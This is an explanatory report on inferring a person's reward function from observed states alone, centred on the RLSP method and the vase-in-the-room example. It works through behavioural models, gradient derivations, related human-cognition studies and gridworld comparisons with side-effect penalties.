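# Inferring reward functions from observed states when the demonstrator's policy is unknown

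## What does it mean to infer a reward from states alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how good they are, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL does the reverse, searching for the reward function given the behaviour. Usually the observer has a record of what the agent did in each situation. In a harder version, the observer sees only the situations, or just the last one, and knows neither the agent's actions nor the rule the agent used to choose them.

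*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates inference from states alone with a household robot. The robot starts work in a room where a woman called Alice has been going about her business, and a breakable vase stands in the middle of the floor. Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door but forgets to add that it should not break anything. The shortest path runs through the vase, and a robot whose reward covers only the door would take it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains how the robot could infer Alice's preference from the fact that the vase is still whole. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. So she most likely wants it intact. The general inference problem is to find which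 reward function explains the state of the room.

### The room as a decision process

Researchers describe such a room as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state $s$ is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice stands and whether the vase is whole. An action $a$ is something she can do, such as taking a step or standing still. The dynamics $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A step onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no action mends it. Alice acts for $T$ time steps, where $T$ is called the horizon. Her policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$.

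The reward function scores states. Shah and Krasheninnikov's robot, like most systems in this line of work, uses a linear one:

$$r(s) = \theta^\top f(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Each feature $f_i$ measures one property of the state, such as the number of broken vases, whether Alice is on a carpet, or whether she is at a particular door. Each weight $\theta_i$ expresses how much she wants or dislikes that property. The designer writes the features by hand, and the observer tries to infer the weights. Without a feature for vases, the weights cannot express Alice's concern for them.

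The rest of this section uses one numerical example. Alice stands in front of the vase with eight time steps left and wants to reach a door on the far side. She can walk straight through the vase or go around it. Each step spent at the door adds 1 to her reward, and each step that the vase lies broken subtracts 0.5. If she goes around, she spends three steps at the door, for a total reward of 3. If she walks straight through, she spends five steps at the door, but the vase lies broken for all eight steps, so her total is 5 − 4 = 1.

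These totals are the values of the two actions. In the usual notation $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward that Alice can expect if she takes action $a$ now and does as well as possible afterwards, so here $Q^*(\text{round}) = 3$ and $Q^*(\text{through}) = 1$. For an Alice who gives broken vases a weight of zero, the values are 3 and 5, and the straight line wins. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the example leaves it out.)

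### Ordinary IRL

Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as that of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The data are trajectories, records of the form $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. If the weights are $\theta$, the probability of such a record is

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_0) \times \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{T}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

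One common approach is to find the weights that make the record most probable. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, instead combines the record with prior knowledge and returns a probability for every reward function, so the observer can see how much doubt remains. In both approaches, the factors $\mathcal{T}$ are the same for every $\theta$ and cancel when the observer compares two rewards. The comparison then depends on how probable each reward makes the recorded actions.

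In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which recorded which way each traveller turned, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

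### Three kinds of evidence

State-action records of that sort are the richest evidence, but they are often unavailable. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand. The robot can log both its joint angles (the state) and its joint torques (the action). A video of the same person doing the task with their own arm contains no torques.

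What the video does contain is a sequence of states, $(s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots)$. The observer now has to allow for every action that could have led from each state to the next:

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_T \mid \theta) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{a} \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\,\pi(a \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The dynamics are inside the sum and no longer cancel. How much information the observer loses depends on the environment. On a grid where every step succeeds, two successive positions reveal the action, so the observer loses almost nothing. The loss is much greater where several actions can produce the same next state or chance plays a large part. Burnwal and colleagues stress a practical advantage of state sequences, which is that the demonstrator and the learner can have different bodies. A slow robot cannot reproduce the motor commands of a fast one, but it may be able to pass through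 the same states.

A single state, as in Alice's room, is the weakest evidence, because the observer sees neither the actions nor the order of events. An intact vase is consistent with Alice having walked carefully around it fifty times or having stood by the door all day. A single state can still carry information, because people leave traces of effort. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged. To interpret such traces, the observer has to know the dynamics or learn them from another source. Otherwise, as Shah and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether a person produced some feature of the state or whether it would have come about anyway. The next section explains how to estimate a reward from one state.

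### What "unknown policy" means

In ordinary IRL, the observer isn't given Alice's policy either, but with enough state-action records can estimate it by counting how often she took each action in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that this kind of estimate doesn't require assuming that her actions were good. Theoretical work often skips the estimation and assumes the observer already knows the full policy.

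An observer who sees only states cannot estimate the demonstrator's policy by counting actions, so the observer instead assumes how the policy depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this assumption a behavioural model and define it as a function from reward functions to policies. Given candidate reward weights $\theta$, the model returns a policy, and the policy and the dynamics together determine the probability of each state. The observer then prefers weights that make the observed states probable.

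So the observer never learns independently how Alice makes decisions. The inferred weights are those that would best explain the states if Alice chose her actions in the assumed way. Ordinary IRL also needs a behavioural model to infer a reward from actions, but there the observer can at least check the model against the recorded actions.

### Three models of behaviour

Most IRL algorithms use one of the three behavioural models that Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

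The simplest is optimality. Alice takes only actions with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s, a').$$

With weights of 3 and 1, she goes round the vase every time. The model is brittle because a single careless step through the vase has probability zero under these weights. If she took one, the observer would have to reject the weights, however often she had gone round before.

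Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rare:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. With $\beta = 1$, Alice goes round with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, about 88%. Only the gap between the two values matters, so values of 103 and 101 would give the same probability.

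The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into what Alice is trying to achieve. She maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when one action is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an even choice between two, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that solves this problem has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a "soft" value in place of $Q^*$:

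$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s').$$

Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive these equations in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and note that they match the standard planning equations, except that a soft maximum replaces the hard one. This makes the model convenient to compute, which helps explain its popularity.

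If going round or through is the last choice Alice makes, both noisy models give an 88% probability of going round (with $\alpha = 1$). Their predictions can differ when the two options lead to different later choices. Suppose that the way round later splits into two equally good paths, while every other step is forced. The Boltzmann value of going round is still 3, because the best path is no better. The soft value, which the maximum-causal-entropy model uses, rises to $3 + \ln 2 \approx 3.69$, and the probability of going round rises to 94%. A maximum-causal-entropy agent therefore favours positions that leave many good options. Skalse and Abate compare it to a traveller who takes a slower direct train over a faster route with connections to miss, and they consider this a plausible model of someone who knows that they make mistakes. Shah and colleagues use the term "Boltzmann-rational"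 for their maximum-causal-entropy Alice.

### What β does

The parameter $\beta$ determines how much an observer can infer from each choice. Suppose the observer sees Alice go around the vase, and compares the hypothesis that she minds broken vases (values 3 and 1) with the hypothesis that she is indifferent to them (values 3 and 5).

| Assumed β | Chance of going round if she minds | Chance if she is indifferent | Odds in favour of "she minds" |
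|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 22,000 to 1 |

The odds assume that the observer thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand. At $\beta = 0$ Alice acts at random, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her wishes. As $\beta$ grows, her modelled choices approach optimal ones. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, which reverses the inference. The table also shows the danger of setting $\beta$ too high. If Alice minds about the vase but trips over it once, an observer who assumes $\beta = 5$ will put the odds that she does not mind at 22,000 to 1.

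Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. If we fix the average amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best available reward, and assume nothing else about those choices, the exponential formula follows. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 1$ corresponds to an average loss of about 0.24 out of a possible 2. Economists derive the same kind of formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but their choices look random because the observer can't see everything that influences them. On this reading, the noise reflects the observer's ignorance rather than any error by Alice.

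Doubling every weight in $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the demonstrator has strong preferences but acts on them carelessly, or has weaker preferences and acts on them carefully. Many algorithms fix $\beta$ at 1, so the size of the inferred weights reflects both the strength of the preferences and how carefully the demonstrator acts on them.

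### Copying a skill and learning what someone wants

People use IRL to acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already described both purposes, which place very different demands on the inferred reward.

When the goal is to copy a skill, the reward is only a means to that end. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026), a real robot learned to pick up and place objects from observations alone. It reached 82% success in under 40 minutes, while a method that copied recorded actions reached 12% on the same budget. Success here depends on whether the objects end up in the right place, so the learned reward doesn't need to resemble what the demonstrator cared about.

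When the aim is to learn what someone wants, the inferred reward is itself the result, so it isn't enough for it to reproduce their behavior. Suppose a carpet runs around Alice's vase, and an observer wrongly concludes that she likes carpets and is indifferent to vases. A robot that uses this reward to copy her walk will follow the carpet and leave the vase intact. But if the same robot is sent to the purple door by a route with no carpet, it will go straight through the vase.

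Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales are little help in predicting what buyers would do under a lower tax. Researchers therefore estimated buyers' preferences and used them to calculate what buyers would choose at other tax rates. If those estimates were wrong, they might still fit the past sales well, but the forecast would fail.

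The robot in Alice's room needs the reward for this more demanding purpose because it has its own task, which Alice never demonstrated. It therefore can't just copy her, and if it is wrong about what she wants, it could break her vase.

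## How can a single observed state reveal a reward?

Shah and colleagues designed a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) for the robot in Alice's room. It uses only the state the robot finds when it first starts up. Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce it with a cruder procedure that would take far too long to run. In that procedure, the observer goes through every possible reward function, simulates everything Alice might have done if that were her reward, and keeps the reward functions whose simulations are compatible with the observed state.

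This procedure picks out preferences that took Alice some effort to satisfy. An intact vase rules out the many reward functions under which she wouldn't have protected it. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase rules out very few.

### One vase, worked by hand

Suppose Alice has to cross the room once. She can walk straight through the vase or take a detour that costs her 1. Let $w$ be the reward she attaches to a broken vase, counted once. The values of her two actions are $Q(\text{through}) = w$ and $Q(\text{round}) = -1$, and a Boltzmann-rational Alice with $\beta = 1$ leaves the vase intact with probability

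$$P(\text{intact} \mid w) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{w}}.$$

If she is indifferent to broken vases ($w = 0$), the probability that the vase is still whole is 0.27. She sometimes goes round it anyway, because the model allows for mistakes and this one loses her little reward. If $w = -3$, the probability is 0.88. Finding the vase whole therefore favours $w = -3$ by about 3.3 to 1. An observer who started with even odds should now put the probability of $w = -3$ at 77%.

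The evidence grows if Alice crossed the room more often. The table treats each crossing as a separate choice with the same probabilities.

| What the observer finds | Chance if w = 0 | Chance if w = −3 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact after one crossing | 27% | 88% | 3.3 to 1 for w = −3 |
| Vase intact after five crossings | 0.14% | 53% | 377 to 1 for w = −3 |
| Vase broken after one crossing | 73% | 12% | 6.1 to 1 for w = 0 |
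| Vase broken after five crossings | 99.9% | 47% | 2.1 to 1 for w = 0 |

With each crossing, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that Alice minds breaking it, because she must have gone round it every time. A broken vase becomes weaker evidence that she doesn't mind, because a single slip is enough to break it, and even if she minds, she has a 47% chance of slipping at least once in five crossings.

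The observer doesn't see the crossings, so the observer has to assume how many there were. This assumption enters RLSP through the horizon $T$. If Alice crossed once but the observer assumes five crossings, the observer will be 377-to-1 confident when the evidence supports only 3.3 to 1.

Treating the crossings as separate choices also leaves out the possibility that Alice plans all five together. She might then break the vase on the first crossing even though she minds, because this lowers her reward by 3 once and saves her five detours, worth 5 in total. In RLSP she does plan over the whole horizon, but the reward counts a broken vase at every time step it stays broken, so breaking it early lowers her total reward more.

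### Adding up the possible pasts

RLSP counts time backwards from the observation. Alice starts in state $s_{-T}$, acts for $T$ steps and leaves the room in state $s_0$, which the observer sees. A past is a complete sequence $\tau = (s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}, s_0)$. For given weights $\theta$, its probability is the same kind of product as for an ordinary IRL record. Since any past that ends in $s_0$ could be the true one, Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all of them:

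$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Alice follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy $\pi_t$, which varies with $t$ because her best choice depends on how many steps she has left. The observer supplies $p(s_{-T})$, a prior distribution over the state in which she started.

That guess affects the result. Suppose the observer finds Alice at the far door and the vase intact, and thinks it equally likely that she crossed the room once or was at the door all along. If she crossed the room, the vase stays intact with probability 0.27 for $w = 0$ and 0.88 for $w = -3$. If she was at the door all along, it stays intact for certain. So the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.63 for $w = 0$, and 0.94 for $w = -3$. The odds in favour of $w = -3$ drop from 3.3:1 to about 1.5:1 because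 Alice may never have had a chance to break the vase.

### The gradient as an average over pasts

The observer can compare likelihoods directly if $w$ has only two candidate values. RLSP has to infer many weights, each of which can take any value, so it uses gradient ascent. It starts from some set of weights, computes how a small change in each would alter $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, moves the weights in the direction that increases this log-likelihood, and repeats.

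The derivation takes one line. Every sum runs over the pasts that end in $s_0$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_{\tau} \nabla_\theta\, p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} \frac{p(\tau \mid \theta)}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \ln p$, and the third uses the definition of conditional probability. The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the gradient that an ordinary IRL algorithm would compute from a full record of the past $\tau$. So RLSP in effect runs ordinary IRL on every possible past and averages the results, weighting each past by its probability given the observed state and the current reward weights $\theta$.

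Gleave and Toyer show that in maximum-causal-entropy IRL with a linear reward, the ordinary gradient for each feature's weight is the feature's total in the demonstrations minus its expected total under the current weights. If Alice's records contain fewer broken vases than expected under the current weights, the weight on broken vases goes down.

That version is accurate when there are many demonstrations. Shah and colleagues needed one that is exact for a single past, and they derived it from the policy formula $\ln \pi_t = Q_t - V_t$, where $Q_t$ and $V_t$ are the soft values. Let $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ be the feature totals that Alice can expect from state $s$ at time $t$ until the end, under the current weights. This turns out to be the gradient of $V_t(s)$. Differentiating the log-probability of a past then gives one term for each choice:

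$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} g_t(s_t, a_t), \qquad g_t(s_t, a_t) = f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big] - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t).$$

The first two parts of $g_t$ together give the features expected after Alice chooses $a_t$, and the last part gives the features expected before she chooses. Each $g_t$ therefore measures how much her choice changed the expected features. If every action has only one possible result, these terms add up to the simpler gradient, which is the features along the past trajectory minus the features expected from its starting state.

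When outcomes are partly random, the exact gradient separates Alice's choices from her luck. Suppose a careless route breaks the vase half the time, a careful one never does, and the current weights make the two equally likely. Before she chooses, the expected number of broken vases is 0.25. If she takes the careless route and the vase survives, the simpler gradient is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which lowers $w$ as if she had been careful. The exact gradient is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, which raises $w$ because she chose the route more likely to break the vase. The simpler gradient works well enough over many demonstrations, where good and bad luck cancel out, but they can't cancel out in a single observed state.

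In the example with the uncertain starting point, suppose the current weight is $w = 0$. If Alice crossed the room and went round the vase, the gradient is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73, because she broke no vases and the expected number is 0.73. If she was at the door all along, the gradient is 0. Given an intact vase, the probability that she crossed is (0.5 × 0.27)/0.63, or about 21%. The average of the two gradients, weighted by probability, is −0.15, so RLSP still lowers $w$, but only about a fifth as strongly as if the observer knew that she had crossed.

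### Computing the average without listing the pasts

There are too many possible pasts to apply the formula by listing them one at a time. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) had already met this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, which covers a broader class of evidence. In their example, someone knows only how long a woman's commute took and wants to infer which scenery she prefers. The likelihood is again a sum over every path that could have produced the observation, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. To compare their methods with the exact sum on 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids, they had to leave out journeys of more than 12 steps.

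Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use simulation to avoid computing the exact sum. For each candidate reward, they compute a policy, sample paths from it, and average the probability that each path would have produced the observation. In a second version, they count how often the simulated data come close enough to the real data. Both versions recovered the reward weights about as accurately as the exact sum on small grids, and also worked on larger grids where the exact sum was infeasible. But when the observation is very specific, such as the exact state of a room, none of the sampled paths may produce it. The estimated likelihood is then zero, which they suggest avoiding by adding a small constant.

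RLSP needs neither a list nor a sample. What happens after time $t$ depends only on the state at time $t$, so the observer can merge all the pasts that pass through the same state at the same time. (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski couldn't rely on this in general, because they allow summaries that depend on the path as a whole.) Each gradient takes four steps:

1. Work backwards from time 0 to time $-T$, computing the soft values and from them the policy $\pi_t$ for every state.
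2. Work backwards again to find the expected features. At time 0 they are just $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$. Before that,

$$\mathcal{F}_{t-1}(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a, s'} \pi_{t-1}(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathcal{F}_t(s').$$

3. Work forwards from time $-T$, keeping two running totals for every state. One is $p_t(s)$, the probability that the room is in state $s$ at time $t$. The other is $G_t(s)$, which takes every past that reaches $s$ at time $t$, multiplies its probability by the gradient it has built up so far, and adds the results. It starts at zero.

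$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s, a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s, a} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, \big(p_t(s)\, g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)\big)$$

4. Look up the two totals for the observed state and divide: $\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$.

In the example with the uncertain starting point, only the past in which Alice crossed contributes to $G$, and its contribution is 0.5 × 0.27 × (−0.73) = −0.098. Dividing by the likelihood of 0.63 gives −0.15, the same answer as before.

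In a room with 10,000 states, five deterministic actions and 20 steps, each pass takes about a million updates. Every change to the weights changes Alice's policy, so RLSP repeats all the passes. A computer can easily do a million updates, but the method has to visit every state, and the number of states multiplies with each object added to the room.

### The prior on the weights

In the vase example, maximizing the likelihood alone never converges on a value for $w$. The gradient after one crossing is negative for every $w$, because it equals minus the probability that Alice walks through the vase, so each step lowers $w$. The chance of an intact vase is 0.88 at $w = -3$ and 0.9999 at $w = -10$, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as $w$ falls.

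The weights can be kept from growing without limit by using a prior, which describes how plausible the observer considers different weights before seeing the room. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian (bell curve) prior over the weights. RLSP includes it by adding the gradient of the log-prior to the gradient of the log-likelihood. If the Gaussian is centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the added term is $-w/\sigma^2$, which pulls $w$ towards zero more strongly the further away it is.

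With $\sigma = 1$, the two forces balance at $w \approx -0.60$ after one crossing and at $w \approx -1.68$ after five. With $\sigma = 2$, a single crossing gives about −1.5. So the intact vase determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends heavily on $\sigma$, which the observer chose.

Shah and colleagues also tried centring the Gaussian on the reward that the designer gave the robot, to combine the robot's task with Alice's preferences. But they point out that Alice gives the robot a task because she wants it to change something, so the task reward will differ predictably from the reward that shaped the room. In their main experiments, they inferred Alice's reward first and then added the task reward.

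### Sampling the whole range of answers

Gradient ascent returns one set of weights and doesn't show how many others fit nearly as well. Shah and colleagues therefore describe a second algorithm, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many sets of weights from the posterior, the distribution $p(\theta \mid s_0) \propto p(s_0 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. This algorithm resembles Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL.

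The algorithm starts from weights drawn at random from the prior and computes their score, the likelihood times the prior. It then proposes a small random change to the weights, solves Alice's planning problem again for the new weights and computes their score. If the new score is higher, the algorithm moves to the new weights. If it is lower, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one, and otherwise keeps the old weights. Either way, it adds its current weights to a list. Over a long run, the share of the list that falls in each region of weights approximates that region's posterior probability.

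If the prior treats $w = 0$ and $w = -3$ as equally plausible in the single-crossing example, the algorithm always accepts a proposed move from 0 to −3. It accepts the reverse move only 31% of the time, because 0.27/0.88 ≈ 0.31. If it proposed only these two values, it would in the long run spend about 77% of its time at $w = -3$, which matches the odds of 3.3 to 1.

In initial experiments this version was slower and noisier than the gradient method, so Shah and colleagues didn't test it further. They suggest that a robot could use it to identify which weights are uncertain, then act cautiously where those weights matter or ask Alice. In one of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's grids, the posterior fixed the ratio between two reward weights quite well but left their overall size uncertain, which a single estimate would not show.

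### Why the observer needs the dynamics and the features

Every step of the computation uses the dynamics $\mathcal{T}$, and without them the observer can't distinguish what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

Suppose a vase gets dusty unless Alice cleans it, which lowers her reward by 1, and let $u$ be the reward she attaches to a dusty vase. If she doesn't care about dust ($u = 0$), she leaves the vase dusty with probability 0.73. If she likes dust ($u = 3$), she leaves it dusty with probability 0.98. A dusty vase therefore favours the odd hypothesis that she likes dust by only 1.3 to 1, which almost any sensible prior will outweigh. Now suppose the observer wrongly believes that dust never settles by itself and that Alice would have to put it there, lowering her reward by 1. The two probabilities become 0.27 and 0.88, and the same dusty vase favours a liking for dust by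 3.3 to 1, because the observer mistakes neglect for effort.

Shah and Krasheninnikov's apple example depends on the same kind of knowledge. A robot that sees a basket of apples near a tree can infer that Alice wants apples harvested, since apples don't get into baskets by themselves. If they did, the robot could learn no more from a full basket than from a dusty vase. As Shah and colleagues point out, the robot can't learn these facts from the one state it is interpreting, so it has to learn them another way, such as from its own experience of acting in the room.

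The features are needed so that the robot can apply what it learns from $s_0$ to other states. Without features, each state would have its own weight, and a reward of 1 for $s_0$ and 0 for every other state would explain the observation very well, since an Alice with that reward would head straight for $s_0$. That reward would be useless to the robot, which would learn only to keep the room exactly as it found it, including the square on which Alice was standing. Features prevent this by making many states share a weight. If Alice's detour lowers the weight on broken vases, the lower weight applies wherever she is, and also when the robot heads for the purple door.

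Shah and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume known dynamics and hand-written features, but necessary when the observer has only one state. They tested RLSP in small simulated rooms where both assumptions hold.

### How people read physical traces

People make such inferences without any training. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) tested how closely human judgments follow a model that, like RLSP, sums over possible pasts. They showed 40 people in the United States pictures of 23 rooms, each a grid of 7 × 7 squares with up to three doors and a possible goal in each of three corners. A small pile of cookie crumbs on one square showed that someone had passed through. Participants used sliders to rate how likely the person was to have been heading for each corner and, in rooms with more than one door,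 to have entered through each door.

To score a combination of door and goal, the model considers each path between them. It multiplies the probability that someone with that goal would take the path by the probability that they would then drop crumbs on that square, and adds up the results for all the paths. The model assumes that a walker is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the way, so the crumbs are twice as likely to land on a given square of a five-square path as on one of a ten-square path. It also assumes that walkers take nearly optimal paths, with almost no wasted steps.

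Participants' average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also predicted when people would be unsure. A simpler statistical model that used surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to participants' answers. In a follow-up, 160 people also saw which doors or goals the walker had used on nine earlier visits, which gave them something like a prior. The correlation was 0.91.

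Another 40 people drew the path they thought the walker had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings matched the first group's slider ratings, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that people reconstruct a path in order to infer a goal. They drew inefficient paths more often than the model did. In the last experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The model fit these judgments less closely, with a correlation of 0.76, and Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that comparing one-person and two-person explanations is harder.

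These results show that people reason much as the model does, but not that their reasoning is accurate, because no real walker had dropped the crumbs. The instructions also told participants that the walker was going directly to one of the three corners. This gave them the assumption of near-optimal behaviour, which an observer in a real room would have to make unaided.

*Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reports that the ability develops early. From a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others shut, young children can infer whether someone was searching for an object and how sure that person was of its location. The review also describes a human counterpart to the problem of dynamics. People, including infants, tend to infer from order that someone created it, but this tendency can disappear or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity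 could have produced the order.

An intact vase is a subtler clue than crumbs or open drawers because it shows that something didn't happen. The study *What happened here?* found support for the idea that children use intuitive physics to infer past actions, even from a conspicuous lack of traces. How much a missing trace reveals depends on what the action would have left behind. In an example from Lopez-Brau and colleagues, an upside-down cup full of rice is hard to lift without spilling grains, so a clean table suggests that nobody touched it. If the cup holds a few large rocks instead, the clean table reveals almost nothing, because someone could have lifted the cup and put it back without leaving any sign.

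## What did the method learn in small simulated rooms?

Testing RLSP on its own would show very little, because the reward it infers usually scores the observed state about as high as any other. A robot that starts in that state can therefore do well by standing still.

Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a job to do as well. They built a set of gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares, and wrote two rewards for each. The true reward covers everything that matters in the room, while the specified reward, the one the robot receives, usually leaves part of it out. The robot plans for a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the specified one:

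$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

The robot's score is the true reward its plan earns, as a fraction of the most that any plan could earn.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters a good deal. In the example with one crossing, RLSP inferred a weight on a broken vase of about −0.60 with a narrow prior and −1.5 with a wider one. If the robot loses 1 unit of specified reward by going round the vase, it will do so only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.60 with the narrow prior or about 1.5 with the wider one. Shah and colleagues tuned this trade-off for every method they compared. That is fair to the competing methods, but a robot in a real house would need a value for $\lambda$ before anyone knew which value worked.

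They compared RLSP with three alternatives. The simplest robot follows the specified reward and nothing else. Another also pays a penalty for every difference between the current features and those it found on arrival, so it maximises $\theta_{\text{spec}}^\top f(s) - \mu \lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$, where $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. The last uses relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as the average loss of access to other states:

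$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s'_t$ is a baseline, which in this comparison is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. $R(x; y)$ is the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. Suppose a room has 1,000 states, all reachable at first, and the vase is whole in 500 of them. Breaking the vase makes those 500 states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5.

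### Five rooms

In the first round of tests, RLSP knew the state in which Alice had started.

| Room | Specified reward only | Penalty on deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
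| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The vase room is the one from the start of this report, where the specified reward covers only the purple door. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because most paths to Alice's own door cross one. This is a mild form of the carpet mistake described earlier, and it did no harm in this room. Both penalties also protected the vase, since breaking it changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

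The next room adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. RLSP inferred negative weights on broken trains and broken vases. The train's position keeps changing, but RLSP put no weight on any particular position because such a weight did not help explain the observed state. The robot penalized for deviations stepped on the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability avoided this mistake because the train would have moved even if the robot had done nothing.

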